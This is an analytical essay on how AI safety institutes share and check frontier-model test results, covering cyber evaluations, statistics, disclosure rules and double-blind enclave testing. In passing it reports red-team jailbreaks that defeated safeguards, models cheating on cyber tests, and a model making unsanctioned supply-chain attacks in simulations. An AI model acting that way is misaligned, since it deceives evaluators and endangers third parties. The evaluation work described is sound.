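Deciding whether to share a result is harder if the danger can't be patched. A warning that a forthcoming model gives real help with biological weapons is hard to separate from the model, and the receiving government may be able to do little with it in six weeks. Thurnherr's answer looks more reasonable in that case, at least for the Network as a whole.

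### Canada's reporting guidance

The Canadian guidance starts from the opposite default. UK AISI, which introduced it with the Network's other guidance in July 2026, called it "a case for maximum transparency". ISED wants evaluators to cover five things:

- what question the evaluation was meant to answer, and for which uses of the model
- how they ran it, including the metrics, the data and the scoring
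- which model or system they tested, with which settings
- how uncertain the results are, and where they may not apply
- which sensitive details they are withholding because sharing them could enable misuse, compromise safety or spoil the test

The last item, selective disclosure, covers dangerous datasets, methods for getting around safeguards, and test items that could leak into training data. ISED also calls for evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer, so readers can account for any conflict of interest.

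The guidance does not list trade secrets as a reason to withhold information. This is its biggest difference from Thurnherr, whose first question is about proprietary information. Because of this omission, an institute that has learned from the guidance how to write a good report may still have to ask the company whether it can send the report to anyone.

ISED also pays more attention to the audience than to the release date. It distinguishes between developers, trusted actors such as governments, and the public, since developers may need every detail of a vulnerability to fix it. Under the Canadian advice, which isn't binding, institutes could send even their methods for getting around safeguards to members of the Network over a secure channel. Thurnherr was more cautious about the Network, perhaps because it had barely started when she was writing.

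### Who can receive a result, and on what terms

The company is usually among the first to hear of a problem, because it can fix the model. The testing institute's own government is an obvious one to tell next. UK AISI, for example, works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, according to Transformer. A testing institute could then tell one ally, the whole Network or the public.

The table below gives a rough judgement of how widely each part could sensibly be shared if the company consents. It is not any institute's policy.

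| Part of the result | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Overall judgement | The Network, if the danger crosses borders | The public |
| Scores with their uncertainty | One or a few allies | The public, without the most revealing breakdowns |
| Tested configuration | One or a few allies | The public, without company secrets |
| Transcripts and logs | The institute's own government | The Network, without attack details |
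| Tasks | Allies with secure storage | Allies with secure storage, plus a few samples for the public |
| Elicitation methods | Allies with intelligence ties | Allies with intelligence ties |

Once a model is released, its scores can be shared much more freely because its existence and strength are no longer secret. Release does almost nothing to make the elicitation methods safer to share. If anything, an attack method is more dangerous once everyone can use the model.

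An institute that sends a result to one recipient will usually want to stop it from going further. Under originator control, a rule used in intelligence work, the recipient needs the supplier's permission to pass information on. If the American institute had sent the British institute a result on Mythos 5.1 under this rule, the British would have needed American permission to share it with Canada.

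An AI test result has no obvious originator. The company supplied the model, but the institute designed the test and produced the score, so both have a claim. It may also be unclear whether the rule covers conclusions that the recipient draws from the result. If British officials read the American result and then told British hospitals to update their software, they would reveal something about the result without passing it on.

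Requiring a company's consent for each recipient gives the company more control, but it takes a lot of paperwork. The American institute has agreements with five companies, and the Network has nine other members. Sharing with all of them would require 45 consents, even if each one covered all of a company's future models.

Giving companies notice is a lighter alternative to asking for their approval. METR sent the participating companies a draft of its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) one week before publication and told them it was not asking for approval. The companies had already been able to remove non-public information about themselves, and could have withdrawn from the exercise at any point.

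Limits on use matter particularly for the EU AI Office because it enforces a law. A company might accept that the office should be told about a danger but object to it using the same report as evidence for a fine. The office could promise not to use the report that way, but it would still know about the problem and could use its own legal powers to ask the company about it.

The testing institute can also wait until release, which has the drawback shown in the waterworks example, or send a summary without the sensitive parts. Readers of a summary need some way to know what is missing. METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 in which a footnote marked each of five redactions. METR thought the stated reasons were broadly right, although one passage labelled as intellectual property was only commercially sensitive. In the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR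 mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions, so some supporting details were removed without any indication to the reader.

The assessment of Anthropic's research in November went further. METR had the right to say whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether the conclusions depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. This level of disclosure is a good minimum for summaries that institutes send each other, although METR found some redactions hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide.

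### How medicine regulators share reports

Medicine regulators have a similar problem. A regulator with few staff may want to rely on a better-equipped regulator's assessment of a drug, but the public version usually lacks the necessary detail and the full version contains commercial secrets. The World Health Organization's *Collaborative procedure in the assessment and accelerated national registration of pharmaceutical products* (2018) sets out a procedure for sharing the full version.

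Suppose a manufacturer has approval from the European Medicines Agency (EMA) and wants to sell the same drug in a country with a small regulator. The steps are roughly as follows:

1. The manufacturer consents to the sharing of information about its product and asks EMA to let it share EMA's reports. The request has to name each regulator that will receive them, and EMA normally replies within ten days.
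2. The manufacturer sends the full reports to the small regulator with its application. If anyone has hidden data in them, the reports must make clear what kind of data is missing and how much.
3. The small regulator may use the reports only to register and supervise this product. It may show them only to people who need them and who have signed confidentiality undertakings.
4. It decides within 90 days. It remains free to say no.
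5. When the purpose has ended, it stops using the reports and destroys its copies, apart from those it has archived under its own rules.

This is close to originator control with two originators, because the regulator that wrote the reports and the company both have to agree. In a related scheme, WHO assesses the medicines itself. According to WHO's *Collaborative Registration Procedure for prequalified medicines and vaccines*, the company signs one consent form per country, and only named staff at the receiving regulator can open the reports, through a secure website.

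Some details would transfer well to AI. The drug has to be the same one that the first regulator approved, down to the formula and the manufacturing site, and the manufacturer has to report approved changes within 30 days. A similar rule for AI would have prompted Anthropic to tell any institute relying on the April results for Mythos Preview about the stronger checkpoint that UK AISI tested in May. WHO's rules also cover cases where a national law forces a regulator to disclose a report. The regulator has to tell the company and the original regulator at once and give them a chance to object. Institutes in countries with freedom-of-information laws would need a similar rule.

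However, an AI company has much less to gain from consenting than a drug manufacturer does. The manufacturer consents because it wants quick permission to sell in the receiving country, whereas an AI company can generally sell its model in Kenya without asking Kenya's institute. The EU is a partial exception because its AI Office is a regulator. To copy the WHO procedure elsewhere, institutes would have to offer companies some other benefit, such as fewer requests for separate tests.

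The medicines procedure also starts after the first approval, so it doesn't cover how to warn other countries about an unreleased product. A leaked drug report would mainly benefit a competitor, whereas a leaked AI report could also help someone carry out an attack. An AI version of the procedure would therefore probably need stricter security than a website with named users, at least for transcripts and elicitation methods.

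### Publication and its fragility

Institutes outside the Network can also read a published result, and no reader needs a security clearance or good relations with the testing institute's government. But a published result contains less detail, and the publisher chooses what to disclose.

The American institute's 2025 evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek shows how much a public report can contain. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the institute compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some private. When testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. A government deciding whether to allow DeepSeek in its offices could use those numbers without seeing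 the private tests.

An institute using the evaluation would also have to consider its source. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the evaluation as proof that "American AI dominates". ISED wants evaluators to disclose this kind of interest, though it doesn't make the numbers wrong. A sceptical institute could run its own tests because DeepSeek publishes the parameters of these models. It could not do so for an unreleased American model, which is where a public report would be most useful.

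The American institute had stopped publishing five months before the Associated Press reported the halt in November 2026. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a reprint from the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in June that Trump administration officials had told the institute to stop publishing its model assessments. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, whose office later asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from UK AISI. The institute kept evaluating models internally and working with other federal agencies, so the government still had access to the results, but outside readers did not.

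In May, the Commerce Department removed its announcement of the testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI within about a week of publishing it, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The *Wall Street Journal* article attributed the removal to instructions from the White House. Public reports could be withdrawn too, so a receiving institute that relies on them should keep its own copies.

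Other public sources only partly fill the gap. UK AISI publishes results too, but it can lose access to American models quickly, as it did in September. Companies also describe some of the institutes' findings in documents about their models, but they choose what to include and usually publish at launch, which is too late for an early warning.

The halt was supposed to last while the administration implemented the executive order of 2 June. The White House declared the order's testing framework complete in August, but the institute was still not publishing in November. The framework might explain why, for instance by making results confidential. But The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that in November the administration declined to give Protect Democracy key documents about the framework, despite a September agreement to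 settle how it would respond to the group's lawsuit.

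## What an institute can do with a result it cannot reproduce

UK AISI published its first results on Mythos Preview in April 2026, within six days of Anthropic announcing the model. The main test was "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that UK AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

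Other institutes could read these results but couldn't repeat the tests. How much this matters depends on how they want to use them.

### Warning banks, agencies and infrastructure operators

A warning needs less precision than most other uses of a result. Two days after UK AISI published, Britain's technology secretary and security minister told business leaders in a letter, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), that AI models were becoming able to do work that used to require rare expertise. Farrell (2026), in *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos*, thought that few governments had ever reacted so fast to a new AI model.

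The ministers advised boards to discuss cyber risks regularly and rehearse their response to an attack, according to Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government*. This advice would have been just as sensible if Mythos Preview had succeeded once or six times.

The ministers also wrote that UK AISI had found the model "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any earlier one. A week later, the communications regulator Ofcom cited the same evaluation in a letter to operators of essential services, but called the model "incrementally more capable" at exploiting vulnerabilities. Each description fits part of UK AISI's findings, which were continued improvement on short, isolated hacking tasks and significant improvement on the simulated network attack. An institute that saw only Ofcom's letter could have taken the result for routine progress, which is a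 good reason to ask for the original report.

Bank supervisors in the euro area had to issue warnings without access to the model. On 13 May Frank Elderson, vice-chair of the European Central Bank's supervisory arm, said that "lack of access is not an excuse for inaction", according to CNA's *ECB urges banks to quickly prepare for AI-assisted cyberattacks*. He wanted banks to quickly fix even minor flaws that they usually left for longer update cycles. *EZB* (Becker, 2026), a German-language Reuters report, adds that he told banks to look for such flaws with the AI tools they already had. Elderson doesn't mention UK AISI in either account, and Anthropic's own announcement may have been enough to prompt his warning.

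A test result can justify a search for weaknesses, but it doesn't identify the ones in a particular bank's systems. While large American banks with early access to Mythos were rushing to fix scores of weaknesses that the model had found in their systems, European banks knew they should look for weaknesses but had no list of them.

### Choosing risks to study and models to compare

An institute can also use results on closed models to predict what open-weight models will soon be able to do. In July, UK AISI reported that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. UK AISI describes the gap as preparation time for defenders.

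On 1 December UK AISI announced that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to reach a comparable level during 2027, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). A receiving institute could use that forecast to decide when to have its own tests ready.

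A result can also save an institute from building a test that will soon be useless. After its April results, UK AISI concluded that simulated networks without defences would no longer separate the best models from one another, so it started work on harder networks. Another institute planning an undefended network could then have dropped the plan, though it is unclear whether any did.

A receiving institute can also compare a closed model with an open-weight model that it can run itself. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, while Mythos 5 nearly completed the whole attack, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. An institute could run GLM-5.2 against a copy of its own tax authority's network and treat the result as a rough minimum for what Mythos 5 could do there. This assumes that Mythos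 5 would also outperform GLM-5.2 on the local network, which is likely but not certain.

This kind of comparison is cheap. A run of 100 million tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write) cost UK AISI about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6. UK AISI hadn't tuned its tests for the two open models, so it may have slightly underestimated their abilities.

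### Judging a company's claims

Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview was exceptionally good at both finding and exploiting software flaws. Willison (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, read UK AISI's evaluation as independent support for this claim. The evaluation supports the claim about exploiting flaws better than the claim about finding them, because UK AISI deliberately built a route to the goal into its test, The Last Ones.

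The research organisation Epoch AI later examined the two abilities separately in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a major advance in exploiting known flaws but was less sure about finding new ones. Companies with access to Mythos reported far more flaws than before, but they were also spending much more on the search. In curl, a code library that other AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

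An outside result can also be evidence against a company's safeguards. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that UK AISI took only six hours to develop a method that got GPT-5.5 to comply with every malicious cyber request in the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept UK AISI from checking the final version. An institute that received this result would therefore know that the earlier safeguards had failed, but not whether the new ones worked.

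In September, UK AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* complained that OpenAI's launch announcement presented the model as much better behaved and left out findings of this kind. Socket has an interest in the subject because it sells software security products, but it also pointed out that OpenAI had described such tests in a more technical document.

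Capability claims are harder to judge from a single number. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build attacks from known flaws. OpenAI used a version with special cyber access and worried that the model had seen some of the material in training. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports tests on real software and hardware. The model solved 63 percent of the "Easy" challenges, 30 percent of the "Medium" ones, 39 percent of the "Hard" ones and none of the "Elite" ones. The difficulty labels should also be read with caution, since the model did better on "Hard" than on "Medium".

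Someone who heard only one of these figures could think the model was nearly unbeatable or fairly limited. The British result from December also showed that the model could take over a well-protected simulated network. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, a Romanian news report, says the behaviour UK AISI saw supports OpenAI's decision to give both Astra models its "Critical" cyber rating.

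### Arguing for access

A worrying result from abroad gives an institute a reason to ask for the model. Farrell argued in April that the EU had legal grounds to ask. The AI Act covers systemic risks from the most capable models, including offensive cyber abilities, and applies even before release if the company plans to offer the model in the EU. The British evaluation was good evidence that Mythos Preview had such abilities. But the argument is weaker for a model that the company doesn't plan to offer in the EU.

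A company can also use test results to argue that access is unnecessary. By May, UK AISI had found that GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview, and OpenAI was offering GPT-5.5 to the EU. The business magazine Raconteur called GPT-5.5 "the next best thing" and suggested that it would let European institutions protect themselves just as well. If the test scores are enough to support that conclusion, the EU had much less reason to insist on Mythos.

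### What 3 out of 10 means

UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts in May. Chance could account for much of the apparent doubling in success rate since April, because ten attempts is a small sample.

The Wilson interval is a standard way to put a range around a success rate from a small number of attempts. If p is the observed rate, n is the number of attempts and z is 1.96 (for 95 percent confidence), the ends of the interval are:

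(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For the April version, with p = 0.3 and n = 10, this gives (0.492 ± 0.343) / 1.384, or about 11 to 60 percent. For the May version it gives (0.792 ± 0.359) / 1.384, or about 31 to 83 percent.

A receiving institute can be sure that the April version could complete the attack, because it did so three times. The institute can't tell whether the model would normally succeed one time in eight or every other time. This uncertainty hardly matters for a warning, because even at an 11 percent success rate, an attacker who could make ten independent attempts would have roughly a 70 percent chance of succeeding at least once. At 31 percent, the chance would be about 98 percent.

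The difference between the versions is less certain than either result. The 95 percent range for the change runs from about 12 percentage points worse to 60 points better. If the two versions were equally good, luck would produce a gap at least this large about 37 percent of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples. UK AISI would have needed about 42 attempts with each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real rise from 30 to 60 percent. All 84 attempts would cost around $7,000 at the price of a run with Opus 4.6, though Mythos Preview may be more expensive.

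Other evidence also suggests that the newer version was stronger. It completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had completed it before. The receiving institute can therefore conclude that the newer version was probably stronger, but it shouldn't tell its government that the success rate has doubled.

These intervals also reflect only the chance variation between repeated attempts on one simulated network, The Last Ones. More attempts on it wouldn't show how often the model would succeed on other networks.

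### Why a score can be both too low and too high

A capability score is usually a lower bound on what the model can do, because elicitation is rarely complete. UK AISI stopped each attempt on The Last Ones at 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached that limit. To compare models over time on shorter tasks, UK AISI allowed only 2.5 million tokens and a simple set of tools, which it acknowledges understates what the models can do. Even so, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time, so these tasks were too easy to establish the limit of its abilities.

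A model that reaches the goal through a flaw in the test can score higher than it deserves, and UK AISI found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. A receiving institute should ask whether the testers read the transcripts and excluded those successes from the score.

A score can also measure the model's ability fairly and still overstate the danger. The Last Ones had no security staff or defensive software, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. UK AISI said it couldn't tell whether Mythos Preview would be able to attack a well-defended system.

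The December test was harder because Zero Energy had automatic protection on its computers, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and no deliberately planted route to the goal. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Even with 12 successes in 12 attempts, the Wilson interval for the success rate extends down to 76 percent.

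UK AISI called these findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. Better tools, a bigger budget or a human helper might have improved the models' performance. But the test was easier than UK AISI had intended, because a configuration error let the models reach protected internal systems from the start, although they still had no passwords. The testers had also switched off a Windows security feature that protects passwords, and the network had neither the latest updates nor a security team.

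The result can therefore fairly be called a "floor" on the models' skill under the test conditions, but not on their chance of breaking into a real company from the internet. Haigh warned that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

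The models UK AISI tested also had their cyber safeguards disabled. OpenAI replied that the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra has stricter limits and that users need separate verification for its cyber functions, according to UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*. These restrictions matter for judging what an ordinary criminal could do now, but less for judging what someone could do with a stolen copy of the model or with an equally capable open-weight model next year.

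Headlines can exaggerate a result too. Several reports said that GPT-6.2 Astra had needed about five hours and $50, but those figures come from its fastest run. A typical run took about 15 hours and cost $168.

### How quickly results expire

The first results on Mythos Preview were arguably already out of date when they appeared. According to Epoch AI, UK AISI had tested an early version, while Anthropic's partners had received a much stronger one on 7 April. Readers of the British report had no way to know this until May.

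Findings about what a model cannot do go out of date fastest. Mythos Preview's failure to complete Cooling Tower held for only about a month. UK AISI had warned against reading too much into that failure, because the model got stuck in the ordinary office network before it reached the industrial controls. The three successes on The Last Ones are likely to stay informative for longer, since a newer version will usually be at least as capable. A company can strengthen or weaken safeguards without changing the underlying model, so findings about them can go out of date in either direction.

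Even institutes that can test the models have trouble predicting how long a result will stay current. UK AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and expected that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Haigh advised organisations to treat any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. An institute that files a result from abroad should record the exact model version and test date, and check for newer versions before relying on the result.

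### Could GPT-5.5 stand in for Mythos?

In May 2026 an EU body could test GPT-5.5 but not Mythos Preview. UK AISI had scored GPT-5.5 at 71.4 percent and Mythos Preview at 68.6 percent on its expert cyber tasks, a difference within the margin of error. It would have been natural to test GPT-5.5 and assume the findings also applied to Mythos Preview.

A difference within the margin of error doesn't show that two models are equal. The published percentages fit 105 attempts per model, perhaps 21 tasks with five attempts each, so GPT-5.5 may have succeeded 75 times and Mythos Preview 72 times. Even if all these attempts were independent, the true difference could range from about 10 points in favour of Mythos Preview to 15 points in favour of GPT-5.5. UK AISI had also given Mythos Preview 73 percent in April, which would have ranked it above GPT-5.5.

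The version of Mythos matters even more:

| | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview, early version | Mythos Preview, newer version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert cyber tasks | 71.4% | 68.6% | – |
| The Last Ones | 2 of 10, later reported as 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Epoch AI's cyber index | 2–3 months ahead of trend | very close to GPT-5.5 | about 7 months ahead of trend |

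Epoch AI's index combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks. The uncertainty ranges for GPT-5.5 (1 to 5 months ahead) and the newer Mythos Preview (3 to 13 months) overlap, but Epoch AI concluded that the newer Mythos Preview was much better at building attacks. Many of the early comparisons used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum, which hid the difference until harder tests came out.

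For GPT-5.5 to work as a stand-in, several things would have to be true:

- Someone has tested both models under the same conditions, and the Mythos version in that comparison is the one the EU is worried about.
- The tests are hard enough to show a difference if there is one.
- The models are similar at the particular thing the EU wants to study. Two models can have the same average score and succeed at different tasks.
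- The EU gets a version of GPT-5.5 with settings and safeguards comparable to those in the original test.

In May the early version of Mythos Preview came close to meeting these conditions for general hacking skill, but the newer version did not. An institute can also learn almost nothing from the comparison about safeguards or about how the models behave when nobody has told them to attack, because OpenAI and Anthropic train their models differently.

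Even with the stand-in, the EU depends on foreign testers, because only an institute that can run both models can show that they are similar. That institute would have to check again whenever one of the models changes.

GPT-5.5 could still have helped the EU with defence. Epoch AI thinks earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview was better at this mainly because it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious. A European bank could therefore have found many of its weaknesses with GPT-5.5, which supports Elderson's advice to use existing tools. But the EU would have needed Mythos itself, or a result from someone who had tested it, to estimate what an attacker with Mythos could do with the remaining flaws.

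### What institutes have to find out at home

Other countries can't learn from UK AISI's tests how vulnerable their own systems are. Even in Britain, interpreting the December result required local knowledge. Zero Energy was a small network without cloud services, real users or old equipment, and UK AISI said such a network would be unusual today. The NCSC, which knows how British organisations protect themselves, judged it possible and "perhaps likely" that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. Kenya or Korea would need someone with similar knowledge of local networks to make that judgement.

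The damage also depends on local conditions. An attack on the British welfare department in late 2026 disabled some of its online services for days. In a country where most people pay by phone, the failure of one payment company might do more harm. A government has to know which services it can't do without and how quickly it could restore them, and it won't learn this from another country's score for a model's hacking ability.

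Another gap is language coverage. One of UK AISI's 2026 benchmarks, on whether AI systems admit to being AI when asked, covered five languages, but the published accounts of the institute's hacking tests include nothing about language. A model that refuses to write a fraudulent bank message in English might agree to write it in Swahili, and native speakers can judge much better whether the message would fool anyone. Kenya's institute could test this on the public version of a model as soon as it comes out. To find out before release, it has to persuade a testing institute to run the Swahili prompts.

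## How a result can be checked without access to the model

Suppose UK AISI agrees to run Kenya's Swahili prompts on an unreleased model, and reports that the model refused 90 of 100 requests for fraudulent bank messages. Kenya's institute can't repeat the test. Before relying on the figure, it has to accept four claims:

- Identity: UK AISI tested the model and version it named.
- Procedure: it ran the test as described.
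- Reporting: the score matches what happened.
- Effort: it tried hard enough to get the model to comply.

A claim in an evaluation report can be false without anyone lying. For example, the company may have supplied a different version of the model from the one it later sells, or a scoring script may have counted garbled answers as refusals.

### Reading the logs

With complete transcripts, a receiving institute can recount the score and check whether the recorded commands match the described settings. It can also find some evidence of how hard the testers tried to get the model to succeed. For example, if the model wrote a working attack that failed only because a tool crashed, the testers should have repaired the tool and tried again.

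A single attempt on The Last Ones could use 100 million tokens, far too many to read in full. UK AISI has released Transect, an open-source tool that helps evaluators follow what a model did, choose which parts to examine closely, and check their interpretation against the transcript.

The receiver can also check a random sample of the transcripts. If the testers scored 20 of 200 attempts wrongly, a sample of 20 would include at least one of the errors about 89 percent of the time. The receiver has to choose the sample, and must be able to tell if the testers change any files afterwards. The testers can make this possible by sending a hash of every file before the receiver chooses. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents that changes if the contents do.

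A log is weak evidence of which model was tested, because the testing software writes the model name into it. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) found that some "system fingerprints", identifiers returned with a model's answers, appeared under more than one model name. Even careful testers may therefore not know exactly which model they tested.

### Comparing scores on an anchor model

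Two institutes can run the same test on an open-weight model and compare their scores. If the scores agree, the institute without access to the closed model has more reason to trust the other's score on it.

Suppose the testing institute's anchor model succeeds in 50 of 200 hacking attempts, and the receiving institute's copy succeeds in 60 of 200. If the attempts are independent, the standard error of the difference is:

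√(0.25 × 0.75/200 + 0.30 × 0.70/200) ≈ 0.045

The observed gap is 5 percentage points, and its 95 percent range runs from about 4 points in the tester's favour to 14 points in the receiver's. The scores are therefore consistent with each other, but also with a serious difference in method. Each institute would need about 1,250 attempts to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference between scores of 25 and 30 percent, which is practical for short questions but not for long simulated attacks.

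Comparing results is most useful when it reveals a large gap, because the institutes can then look for the cause. The nearest precedent is an early joint exercise of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, in which American, British and Singaporean teams tested the same model. They recorded settings such as temperature and maximum answer length, used two testing platforms, and discussed how their methods affected the results. Their aim was to compare methods rather than to decide whether to trust a score on a closed model.

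Agreement on the anchor suggests that the tester's equipment works and that both institutes understand the test the same way. It is only indirect evidence that the tester put enough effort into testing the closed model, since testers may tune their prompts and tools for one model and not another. It is no evidence that the tester ran the right version of the closed model or reported its score correctly.

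The receiver needs the tasks to run the comparison, and tasks are among the hardest parts of a result to share. The anchor, the model both institutes test, also has to be capable enough to succeed at the tasks sometimes, because two scores of zero would agree even if the institutes had tested it very differently.

### Sending sealed tests

Kenya's Swahili prompts would be a sealed test if nobody outside its institute had seen them before UK AISI ran them. UK AISI would return the model's raw answers and Kenya would score them itself, which would remove most of the risk of a reporting error. Kenya would also control part of the effort by choosing the prompts.

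A sealed test gives better evidence of which model was tested when the model succeeds than when it fails. If no model the receiver can run solves its tasks, but the returned answers solve 15 of 20, a stronger model probably produced them. If the answers solve none, the tester may have used a weaker model by mistake or left the safeguards on. Sealed tests can therefore provide stronger confirmation that a model has a dangerous capability than that it lacks one.

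OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for working with private data, has tried a similar procedure on training data. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs' training data* describes an outside evaluator who wanted to know whether a private dataset contained documents about certain biological agents. The evaluator wrote a search program and tested it on invented data. EleutherAI, the research group that held the dataset, reviewed the program, ran it on more than 200,000 documents, and returned only a summary.

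The search for one soil bacterium found 79 percent of the relevant documents. The search for influenza found only 57 percent, and about four in five of the documents it flagged were irrelevant. The evaluator could not easily improve the search without seeing the documents. OpenMined concluded that evaluators should measure how well a test works before sending it. An institute with a sealed test could take that measurement on open-weight models. OpenMined acknowledged that the evaluator still needed better assurance that EleutherAI had run the program as specified and on the promised data.

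The tasks may not stay secret for long. The testing institute sees them when it runs them, and the company can see them too if they pass through its servers. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of leaked test data in about half of 31 models. Companies can promise not to keep records of the prompts, but Trask and colleagues warn that data may still leak by accident. To be safe, a receiving institute might have to write new tasks for each model.

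### Keeping the test and the model secret from each other

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that an evaluator's secrets need as much protection as the company's. They define the problem with four sets. P_M is what the model's owner wants to hide from the evaluator, and R_E is what the evaluator needs from the owner. P_E and R_M are the evaluator's secrets and the owner's needs. A mutual privacy problem exists when both overlaps contain something:

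P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

An evaluator needs to know the exact model version, but the company may have a commercial reason to hide it. The version that does best in a safety test may not be the one customers like most, so the company could swap versions between the test and the release. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier that reveals nothing else about it. There can be a similar conflict over the test code, which the evaluator may want to keep secret and the company may want to inspect before letting it run.

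Bucknall and colleagues also worry about leaked tasks. They give the example of OpenAI's o3, which was tested only on the "semi-private" version of the ARC-AGI puzzles because a fully hidden version would have had to pass through OpenAI's servers. They add that a company that knows how an evaluator scores answers can build its model to score well.

The word "necessary" in the paper's title is probably too strong, because UK AISI has found serious weaknesses in models without using this kind of protection. But a receiving institute can't see how well the ordinary promises of confidentiality worked, so the argument is stronger for institutes that receive results than for those that test the models.

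A secure enclave can protect both sides' secrets. It is an isolated part of a computer whose memory the processor encrypts, so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses a key derived from them to sign a hash of the software running in the enclave. This signed statement is called an attestation. A double-blind evaluation then works roughly as follows:

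1. The company and the evaluator agree on a test, and one of them starts the enclave. That party can switch it off but has no other special powers.
2. Both check the attestation to make sure that the enclave is running the software they expect.
3. The company uploads its encrypted model and the code that runs it. The evaluator uploads its encrypted tasks and scoring code.
4. Each side reviews the other's code. Either side can hide passages, but the hidden code may use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
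5. After both approve, the enclave runs the test and releases the result to the agreed recipients.

In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in August that Google DeepMind had used this method on one of its own models, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. OpenMined supplied the software, PySyft.

One of the two outside evaluators was the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that Miles Brundage launched in January to promote independent audits, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). AVERI used prompts from AILuminate, a benchmark run by MLCommons. These prompts covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime, and no model had ever processed them. The other evaluator was Singapore's institute, which used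 its own private prompts to look for harmful content in a Singaporean context.

According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the model's weights (its parameters), and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the responses. The technical report by Trask and colleagues shows that the procedure can work when both sides have real secrets to protect, but it gives no scores, so it does not show how safe the model was. Both accounts come from participants in the evaluation.

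An earlier trial used only stand-ins for the secrets. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 test with UK AISI and Anthropic that ran GPT-2, an old public model, on five rows of biology data. The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and the participants spent the rest writing and approving the test, even though they were all on the same call. In 2026 the main bottleneck was still the human work of legal agreements and code review.

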